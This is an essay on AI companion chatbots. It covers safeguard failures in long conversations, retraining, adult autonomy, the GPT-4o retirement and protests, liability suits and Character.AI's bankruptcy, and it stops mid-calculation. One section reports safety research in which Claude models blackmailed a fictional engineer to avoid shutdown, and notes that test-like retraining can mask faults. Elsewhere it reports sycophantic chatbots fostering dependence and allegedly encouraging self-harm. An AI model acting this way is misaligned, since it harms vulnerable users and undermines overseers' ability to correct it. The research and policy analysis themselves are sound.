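### Long conversations and new models

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer its training should have prevented. This weakness is especially serious in an AI companion, because people use it for long conversations.

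By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. That is real progress, but if one such conversation in twenty still fails, a user who has one every night can expect a failure about every three weeks. The tests also cover single long chats, while a relationship with a companion runs over hundreds. In August, OpenAI said it was still researching how to make its models behave reliably across separate conversations.

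Testing has improved since then. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test made with more than 80 licensed experts and says that most earlier tests focused on emergencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report on an October 2026 update, includes that test and simulated users who try to draw the model into bad replies about mental health. These methods suit companions better than the earlier tests did, because a companion's users may be in trouble for months without an emergency.

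A company has to repair the product again each time it replaces the model. Sometimes the new model is better. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled challenging requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and applied its rules for under-18s more consistently. But OpenAI's tests of its GPT-Live voice models had mixed results. The full-size version scored higher than the older voice model on self-harm (0.96, up from 0.89) but lower on emotional reliance (0.82, down from 0.88), which was its lowest score in any category.

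A drop of 0.06 on one difficult test is small, but it suggests that a company can't assume an earlier repair still works, particularly in a voice product, which may be easier to get attached to. Outsiders will also struggle to follow the trend over several years, since OpenAI warned in 2025 that its methods would change and that later measurements might not be comparable.

### Whether retraining carries over to new situations

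No company can train a model on every conversation a lonely person might have. Repair therefore depends on generalization, which means that the good behavior a model learns from its training examples has to carry over to situations those examples did not cover.

The most useful experiments on this come from Anthropic, which develops Claude, and concern a different fault. In staged scenarios, some Claude models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model misbehaved in three such scenarios.

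Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples, similar to the test, in which an AI behaved properly. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included the reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with more data.

The repair had worked by that measure, but training on examples like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits that covered other situations. The researchers consider this kind of repair risky because it makes the fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

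The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Although these conversations are quite unlike the test, where the AI itself has the dilemma, they reduced misbehavior about as much as the previous method with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehavior stayed at 19%.

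Blackmail in a fictional office is very different from emotional dependence, so the percentages are not evidence about AI companions, but the pattern is still relevant. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, and a chatbot that fails to mention a crisis line may have one. Fostering dependence is a broad fault, which can appear in a joke or a goodnight message as easily as in a conversation about loneliness. Training on examples that resemble the test could improve the score without changing most of the behavior.

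The same repair may also work differently on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, which teaches a model how it should behave. The models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about the principles they should follow. A small companion company therefore can't safely assume that another developer's published fix will work on its own model.

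More encouraging evidence came in August 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude, working largely by itself, had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of fault in other models, including sycophancy. Anthropic measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, so a rise from 60 to 90 out of 100 would count as 75%. The results ranged from 26% to 96% across the ten faults, and the best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during the research. In a separate trial, 60 hours of this work brought an unfinished model close to the alignment scores of the released one. Repairs may soon be much cheaper than they were in 2025. However, Anthropic did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

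In December 2026, one of the company's own researchers wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. So retraining can change behavior beyond the examples it uses, but a developer has to show that it did so in each case, using tests that played no part in the repair.

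### When to stop repairing

No result can prove that a system is beyond repair, because an untried method might still work. A company that waits for such proof will never stop trying to repair it. It makes more sense to ask what evidence would show that the company should stop trying to repair the product while people are still using it.

One such result would be a persistent gap between scores on the developer's tests and scores on an outside group's. The outside group could write tests that the developer never sees, including simulated relationships that last for months. If only the scores on the developer's own tests rose after each repair, the repairs would not be improving the companion's behavior more generally. If this happened once, the repair method might be poor. If it happened again after the developer had tried better training data, filters and routing, there would be little reason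 to expect the next repair to work.

A second sign would be that the replies improve but users are no better off. Companies often release updates in stages, so they could give a repaired version to a randomly chosen group a few months early and compare that group with everyone else. Bad replies might fall by 80% in the repaired version, including on hidden tests, while its users remained as isolated as the others and found it as hard to stop using the product. The harm would then seem to come from having a simulated partner at all, as Public Citizen's report argues, and better replies would not remove it.

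A repair can also prevent harm by removing what people came for, as when Replika removed erotic role-play. Some users may no longer see an AI companion as a companion if it keeps steering them back to their friends. If that is the only safe version, the company is choosing between restricting the product and withdrawing it, and it should tell its users so.

The case for repair also depends on how long the repair takes. In April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling back the faulty update about five days after it began to reach users. But more than five weeks passed between OpenAI's public admission of the problem with long conversations and the release of the retrained model, and ChatGPT stayed open to everyone in the meantime. Leaving a product unrestricted for five days while engineers fix it is easy to defend. When a repair will take months and the danger is suicide, a company that wants to keep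 the product running should at least limit the conversations or users most at risk until outsiders have tested a fix.

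## The case for leaving the choice to adults

A company that restricts or repairs a companion to protect its users also protects some adults who would rather take the risk. Adults may drink alcohol, climb mountains and ride motorcycles, although all of these kill people every year. Most societies set age limits and safety rules for such things and otherwise leave adults alone. On this view, an adult who knows that a companion has harmed some of its users should be free to keep talking to it.

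Under this argument, an AI companion could stay available even if it caused more harm than it prevented, as long as its users understood the danger and wanted it anyway.

### The argument from autonomy

Paternalism means interfering with people against their will for their own good. The best-known argument against it comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Individual Freedom*, an excerpt from *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that a person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him to do anything. In Mill's view, others may reason or plead with him, but may use force only to prevent harm to someone else.

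*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) separates two objections that liberals make to paternalism. The first is that a policy of allowing it tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The second is that people have a right to run their own lives, which paternalism violates even when it leaves them better off. Good enough evidence could defeat the first objection but not the second, which is partly why studies of AI companions are unlikely to end the argument.

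The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope lists further objections, including the "best judge" argument that people know their own interests better than a distant authority does. Someone who seems to an outsider to be wasting every evening on a chatbot may know that the alternative was drinking alone. Pope also lists the developmental value of choice, meaning that people become better at making decisions by making them. This argument is weaker for AI companions, since Bernstein worries that they deprive people of practice with one another.

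Gerald Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* that Mill's position allows more interference than it seems. If the case against paternalism rests on its consequences, it creates only a presumption against interfering, because outsiders sometimes know better. If it rests on the value of free choice, it leaves room for restrictions that protect a person's ability to choose later. Mill, for example, would not have let people sell themselves into slavery. The same reasoning applies, much more weakly, to an AI companion that users find hard to leave.

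Many philosophers accept a milder form of interference called soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks another language, a soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist might still stop him. Defenders of user choice can accept soft paternalism, so much of their dispute with critics is about whether users understand the risk and could stop using the system if they wanted to.

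Mill's argument works better against a law that bans AI companions for adults than against a company that withdraws one, because he was writing about compulsion by society, and a company that stops offering a product doesn't compel anyone. The argument still has some force against the company, because only OpenAI can offer GPT-4o, whereas a drinker whose local bar closes can go to another one. But people's right to run their own lives doesn't oblige a company to run a particular model forever.

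### OpenAI's principle

OpenAI has adopted a version of this view. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that the company's internal phrase is "Treat our adult users like adults." For example, he wrote that ChatGPT would not flirt much by default but should flirt with an adult who asks for it. He said the company aims to give users as much freedom as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom."

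The principle depends on what counts as harm. For Mill, only harm to other people would justify compulsion. If OpenAI also counts harm to the user, it can restrict anything it thinks is bad for that user, and the principle leaves adults much less freedom than it seems to. OpenAI appears to use the broader meaning. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, Altman said the new freedoms would not apply "across the board" and that OpenAI would treat users in a mental-health crisis very differently. This is close to soft paternalism and resembles the rule in many places that bars may not serve someone who is already drunk.

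In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated "the serious mental health issues" and would relax most restrictions, and that it would later allow erotica for verified adults (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). After criticism, he replied that OpenAI was not "the world's moral police" and compared the plan to age ratings for films (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman Pushes Back on Moral Policing as ChatGPT Prepares Adult Mode*).

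OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice and then shelved it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes objections from staff and investors, and warnings from the company's advisers that sexual chats could create unhealthy attachments. OpenAI had promised adults the choice, but it now said it would first do long-term research on the effects, much as supporters of proof before sale recommend. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

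### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o tested the principle. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, it also removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. "ok, we hear you all on 4o," Altman wrote on Reddit (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). He added that OpenAI would watch how many people used the model when deciding how long to keep it.

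In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some emotional messages with a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced this routing as a safety measure, but to people who had chosen GPT-4o it looked like a secret substitution. In a public question session in October, Altman said that some users loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want." He still promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

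On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Its main reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were ready to replace it, with better personalities and adjustable warmth and enthusiasm. In the same post, OpenAI said it was still working toward a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults."

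The announcement did not mention harm, but *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article available from To Vima, reported it as another reason. People briefed on the decision said that officials in internal meetings found GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. Lawyers suing OpenAI over GPT-4o said their lawsuits had helped push the company to act.

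The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems, because low use was partly a result of OpenAI's own decisions about access. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the figure meant about 100,000 people a day, and the Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat, yet OpenAI counted its users as a share of everyone on ChatGPT. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. That is still a small minority, and a company can reasonably stop maintaining a product for 2% of its customers.

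Some customers kept access to GPT-4o after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could use the model in their custom chatbots until April 3. Developers could also keep building on most versions through the API, the service that lets other software send requests to a model. The exception was chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists for removal from the API on February 17.

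As of early December 2026, developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI plans to shut both down on January 14, 2027. It gave developers three months' notice, while people who talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT got fifteen days' notice of its retirement there.

### The #Keep4o protest

The campaign to save the model, known by the hashtag #Keep4o, continued after the retirement. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, lists 23,930 signatures on the main petition by October 11, 2026. It also describes how the demands shrank, as users first asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, then to stop answering with another model in its place, then to publish GPT-4o's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that others could run it. By July 2026, one coalition was asking OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights.

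Some users described practical needs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one who called the model "a vital accessibility aid" and describes another, recovering from a chronic illness, who used it to manage energy levels and prepare questions for medical appointments. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Nobody can check what would have happened to Estrella without the model, but as the best-judge argument holds, these users know things about their own lives that OpenAI doesn't.

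The most careful study of the protest, Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), covers 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both.

Lai then tested whether people who complained about losing a choice protested differently from the rest. A program searched the posts for words about lost choice and for protests based on rights or on grief and friendship. The language of rights appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of other posts. The use of grief or friendship language did not clearly differ between the two groups. Rights language appeared in 52% of posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed".

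That last figure comes from only 31 posts. The link also results partly from Lai's definition of rights-based protest, which includes talk of choice and consent. Someone complaining that OpenAI forced a change on them is likely to use such words. Only 72 of the posts, about 5%, explicitly described a choice being taken away, although the word search missed some. The posts came from 381 accounts, whose owners cared enough to join a public campaign.

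Lai treats the numbers as associations but concludes that taking away users' choice was a key catalyst of the protest. The study can't establish that, because it has no comparison group of users who lost the model gradually or with their consent. It does show that some users objected to the way OpenAI removed the model as well as to losing it. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A company could meet part of that objection by giving users longer notice and a say in the timing, even if it withdrew the model.

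### Minors and dependence

Mill did not extend his principle to children, and OpenAI doesn't either. Altman wrote that for teenagers the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. But telling teenagers from adults is difficult. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's system misidentified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. With 100 million underage users a week, that error rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version.

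OpenAI can lower that number by treating every doubtful case as a minor, as Altman said it would, but then more adults have to prove their age. For someone who talks to a chatbot about sex or depression, handing over an official ID is a real loss of privacy. The case for adult choice still holds, but adults can have that choice without proving their age only if the company accepts that many children will have it too.

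Dependence is a harder problem because it affects adults who know the risks. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who would let the state prevent purely self-harming conduct only when it is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is. Someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to spend less time with an AI companion may meet the first condition. Alcohol also causes dependence, but an AI companion, unlike alcohol, can send users messages asking them to come back.

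The #Keep4o protest does not by itself prove that users were dependent on the model, though some critics treat it as proof. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the view of one critic, Terre, that the model had become so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement. This may be true of some users, but people also protest when a town closes its library, and if protest proved dependence, every objection to a withdrawal would count as a reason to go ahead with it. Better evidence would be whether users can cut down when they try, whether they are losing contact with friends, and whether they still want the companion after a month without it. Estrella, for example, says he became closer to his parents.

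### What companies know, and harm to other people

Adults can accept a risk only if they know about it, and a company that deploys an AI companion knows much more about it than its users do. A user may be the best judge of whether comfort from a late-night conversation is worth some danger, but can't know how often such conversations go wrong, while the company has the logs. A sycophantic companion makes this worse, since a user who asks it whether their relationship is healthy may get a flattering answer.

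The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarises a New York Times report that managers overrode an internal team's warning about sycophancy in a planned update because they prioritised engagement. If this was the April 2025 update that OpenAI later rolled back, the report is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that none of its testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. Either way, users couldn't have known about the team's worries when they decided how far to trust the model.

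By October 2025, paying users had heard Altman say that GPT-4o harmed some people, but they didn't know how many or what those people had in common. If OpenAI officials retired the model partly because they couldn't contain the harm, the company should have said so in January. Some users might then have left willingly, and others could have argued about the real reason. A company that appeals to adult choice but withholds this information is asking users to accept a risk without telling them what it knows about it.

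The autonomy argument also does not cover harm to other people. *On Liberty* allows society to control acts that hurt others without good reason, and one of the lawsuits over ChatGPT concerns a user who killed another person. No court has found that the chatbot caused that death. If an AI companion did make some users dangerous to others, the users' consent would not justify the harm, because the victims had not consented.

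This exception should not be stretched too far. A parent who withdraws into an AI companion may hurt a child, and a suicide devastates a family, but almost everything a person does affects someone close to them. Mill looked for a specific duty that the person had violated, so he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty but not a man merely for being drunk. For AI companions, this suggests stepping in when a user threatens someone, not whenever a relative disapproves. OpenAI already says it may have people review threats to someone's life, which it can do without withdrawing the model.

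Users' preferences can also affect other people in a less obvious way. According to the Journal, researchers trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of replies. Like the thumbs-up signal, these choices can push the model toward flattery for everyone, including those who wanted honesty. A company could avoid this by keeping a warmer model separate and not training the default model on the preferences of the warmer model's users.

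### Warnings, opt-in access and self-set limits

Companies can respect adult choice and still try to reduce the harm. The mildest way is to warn people, which Mill would have approved of because a warning leaves the decision with the user. But there is little evidence that warnings about companions change what attached users do. People kept choosing GPT-4o after months of news coverage about delusions and after Altman's public admission. The usage figures don't show whether they ignored the danger or understood it and decided the model was worth it. A useful warning would have to be more specific than "this may be harmful". It could describe early signs of trouble, such as losing sleep or hiding the chats from family, and appear when a user's pattern of use begins to match them.

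With opt-in access, people get the riskier product only if they ask for it. GPT-4o was in effect opt-in from August 2025 to February 2026, because users had to pay and then select it. This kept casual users away, since only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. It is less clear whether it reduced harm, because the people who remained were probably the most attached to the model, and officials reportedly still found the harm difficult to contain.

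A monthly fee is also a poor test of whether someone understands a risk. A company could instead ask for proof of age, explain what it knows about the harm, and make users wait a few days before they can use the model. It could also close the model to new users, as Public Citizen recommends for a phase-out, so that nobody else becomes attached to it. Lai cites research on other software suggesting that people adapt better to changes they can opt into than to changes a company imposes. This supports making a safer replacement optional at first, but the research is about frustration with updates, so it doesn't show that users would be safer.

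Lai also recommends planned endings for companions, with archives or continued access to old models. 量子位 reports that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists, and that it kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. Publishing GPT-4o's weights, as the campaigners want, would give adults far more freedom than continued access does. But anyone could then run the model without age checks or crisis protections, and OpenAI could no longer fix it or take it back.

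Self-set limits address dependence most directly, because users decide in a calm moment what they will be able to do later. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes quiet hours, set by teenagers or their parents, during which the chatbot is unavailable. Adults could use the same feature. Quiet hours would help little if users could switch them off at 2 a.m. with one tap, so a stricter limit should take effect at once and a looser one only the next day. Mill would probably not object, since users would be restricting only themselves. However, the people most dependent on a companion may never set a limit, and the company has little commercial reason to encourage them. It could offer the choice to all new users during sign-up, before they become attached, and publish how many keep to the limits they set.

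## The case for letting liability decide

Safeguards such as self-set limits cost a company money, so it has little reason to offer good ones unless harm costs it money too. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, would provide that reason. On this view, the company can decide whether to keep an AI companion on the market, and no regulator needs to. The company knows it must compensate anyone its product injures, so it withdraws the product if it expects to pay out more than it earns.

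Liability leaves the decision about whether to keep a system running to the deployer, which has the chat logs and can change the product quickly. A company with a harmless companion chatbot pays nothing and doesn't have to wait years for approval. Injured people also get compensation, which neither a ban nor a warning gives them.

### Negligence and Hand's formula

Most injury claims accuse someone of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

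*B < P × L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose an AI companion causes two deaths a year, and a safeguard would prevent one of them. The safeguard costs $4 million a year, counting engineering, lost subscriptions and any help that users lose. If a court values a death at $10 million, the company is negligent to leave the safeguard out, because it costs less than the harm it would prevent. But if the safeguard would prevent only one death every five years, the expected saving is $2 million a year, and the company can lawfully leave it out.

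Juries rarely see such a calculation, but they weigh the same quantities when they ask what a reasonable company would have done. For AI companions, *P* is the hardest of these to estimate.

Negligence law also gives a company little reason to ask whether it should offer the product at all. In the example, a company that installs the safeguard has been careful and owes nothing for the death that still happens each year. The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, closes this gap. If the companion earns $6 million a year and the company must pay $10 million for the remaining death, it will withdraw the product.

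But strict liability could lead a company to withdraw a product that does more good than harm. If the same companion talks three people out of suicide every year, nobody pays the company for saving those lives, but it still has to pay for the one death it causes.

### Defective design and the duty to warn

American law also allows claims about the product itself. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its usefulness. In many states the injured person must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. For an AI companion, the alternative could be a version that stops a romantic role-play when the user mentions suicide, or an earlier model that flattered users less.

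California law is more favorable to injured people. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once someone shows that a design caused an injury, courts can require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This partly reverses the burden of proof, as Bernstein wants, but only after somebody has been hurt.

The test works poorly if the simulated relationship itself does the harm, because no alternative design would keep the product and remove the danger. American courts have been reluctant to declare a whole category of product defective, which is one reason cigarettes are still on sale. So a successful design claim is much more likely to change an AI companion than to end it.

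A maker must also warn users about dangers that it knows of, or should know of, and that they wouldn't recognize themselves. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. Someone harmed in such a conversation earlier that year could argue that OpenAI should have told users sooner. They would usually also have to show that a warning would have changed what happened, which is difficult if the user was already attached to the chatbot. A warning also doesn't excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer.

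### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her allegations included negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She asked for damages and an order to stop the company from using her son's data to train its models.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, and that its app isn't a product in the legal sense. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech at that stage. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas in the conversations. This distinction is hard to apply to sycophancy.

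The company immediately sought to appeal, arguing that users have a First Amendment right to receive information from AI, according to *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (MLex, 2025). No appeals court decided that question in this case, because Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle the lawsuit and several others, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to, and no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

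The lawsuits probably changed the product more than an award of damages would have. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report, lists the changes that followed the lawsuits, including pop-ups about mental-health resources and the end of back-and-forth chats for under-18s. California's companion law also contributed to the decision to end those chats.

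### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court that August, alleging that GPT-4o had deepened his dependence on it and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

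Besides damages, the Raines asked the court to order:

- age verification and parental controls
- refusals of self-harm requests that users can't get around
- an automatic end to conversations that seek instructions for self-harm
- warnings about psychological dependence
- quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

These orders would greatly change ChatGPT but leave it on the market. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the suit, before any court ordered it to.

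Some of the requested changes could also do harm. If ChatGPT ended a conversation with a suicidal person, it might leave them alone when they are most at risk. A company can reverse a safeguard that turns out badly, but if a court ordered it, the company must first persuade the court to change the order.

### The states' lawsuits

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on January 8, 2026. In the complaint, the state's Attorney General argues that the company designed its characters to entice children and put engagement ahead of their wellbeing. In October the state released passages it had blacked out. In them, the state alleges that some chatbots encouraged self-harm and disordered eating in 2025, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*. Oberoi tried the app and couldn't reproduce the behavior.

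One of those passages could matter more in court than the worst transcripts. It describes a user who emailed the company's help center in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had mocked their mental illness and urged suicide. If the email is genuine, the company would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

Kentucky's consumer-protection law lets the state ask a court to stop an unlawful practice and impose fines of up to $2,000 for each willful violation. A court order could force changes to age checks or characters, and large enough fines could make the product not worth running.

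On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Texas also sued that month. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependence, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

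A state that accuses a company of deceiving its customers doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused anyone's death, so its case is easier to win than a family's. The drawback is that a company that loses may not have to change its chatbot. State consumer-protection laws generally let judges forbid a deceptive practice and impose penalties, and OpenAI could end the deception by describing ChatGPT's risks accurately. The claims about children's data would be harder to satisfy without changing the product, because OpenAI would have to know which users are children.

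Including Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, Bernard and Hendrix count nine states whose courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after family lawsuits against it had ended and while Kentucky's was still open. The company's finances suggest that liability was not the main cause, although the case might look like an example of liability forcing a harmful companion off the market.

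The best evidence is a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, Character.AI's chief executive. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes it in detail. In August 2026 the company took in $5.3 million, close to half of it from advertising, and had an operating loss of $8 million to $9 million. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) also cites the declaration, reporting that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January to August.

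Those two costs total about $9.5 million a month, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Even with no legal fees or other expenses, Character.AI would have lost at least $4 million a month.

The company was also losing money long before the lawsuits. In January 2024, nine months before Garcia sued, subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million a month, and the company did not yet sell advertising in its app. Its computing costs averaged $13.8 million a month that year.

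Legal trouble still played a part. Adams publicly blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). In a court application, the company named its high costs first and said possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators contributed to them. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

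The lawsuits probably did most of their damage by frightening investors. Many AI companies lose money and survive by raising more. In 2025, Character.AI's executives discussed raising a few hundred million dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The company couldn't survive its running costs without new money, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators deterred investors. Nobody can tell from these filings whether it would have found a backer otherwise.

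Disney may have influenced the timing of the bankruptcy filing. It offered $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's technology and had already hired the company's previous chief executive. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) summarizes a WIRED report that Disney asked the company to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could buy assets without taking on the legal claims. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) refers to an agreement with Disney dated September 18, more than three weeks before the filing. This is consistent with WIRED's report but doesn't prove it. If the report is true, it would explain why the company sold itself through a bankruptcy court, but not why it was losing money.

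### A product that outlives its owner

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a form of American bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. The filing pauses most private lawsuits against the company. States can usually continue enforcement cases, but they have to join the other creditors to collect any money.

Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally means that the buyer gets the app and people with claims against the old company must seek payment from the sale proceeds. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, so an injured user could prove that the app harmed them and still recover very little.

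Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale had to deal with child safety and privacy. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) describes the group as bipartisan. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it went bankrupt. The states wanted users to be able to delete their data before the sale. They also wanted any buyer to check ages by more than a stated birthdate, restrict minors' open-ended chats, and remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists. They warned that a buyer could undo the company's voluntary limits on under-18s.

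The states' notice was not binding. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the judge indicated at a hearing on October 30 that he would overrule objections to the auction rules. The draft contract the company filed on November 5 for buyers of the app contained none of the states' nine conditions. It also specified that investigations by attorneys general would not count as a serious problem with the business.

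On December 2, Character.AI announced the result of the auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would buy the app, the brand and the models for more than $32 million, and Disney would get its license for $20 million. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls the main buyer a "mystery company." As of December 5, the sales still need court approval, and a hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

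According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18 users. This gives the states part of what they wanted, but it covers only users whom the company has identified as minors. The states believe that Character.AI misclassified many children as adults between 2022 and 2025, and those children's chats would go to the new owner. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high safety standards but mentions no binding rule about admitting minors in future.

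The company failed, but its companions kept running. The new owner will be liable for any harm it causes, but nobody outside the deal knows how much it could pay. Lawmakers could require companion companies to carry liability insurance, as most states do for drivers, so that some money would be available if a company collapsed. Insurers would then have a reason to charge more for risky designs, although they would have as much trouble estimating *P* as everyone else.

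### Delay, proof and secrecy

Garcia's case lasted about 15 months and ended without a trial. Adults could use Character.AI throughout, and minors could chat with its characters for the first year. The company's safety changes suggest that the threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behavior faster than the lawsuit itself. But the threat only works for harm that someone is likely to sue over. Few people will hire a lawyer because they lost two friends and a lot of sleep after using an AI companion, so a company can do small amounts of harm to many people and rarely pay for it.

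Proof of causation is a bigger difficulty. In a civil case, the injured person normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Take the earlier example of a companion whose million users have 3,000 mental-health crises in a year, 200 more than they would have had without it. From those totals alone, the chance that the companion caused any particular crisis is:

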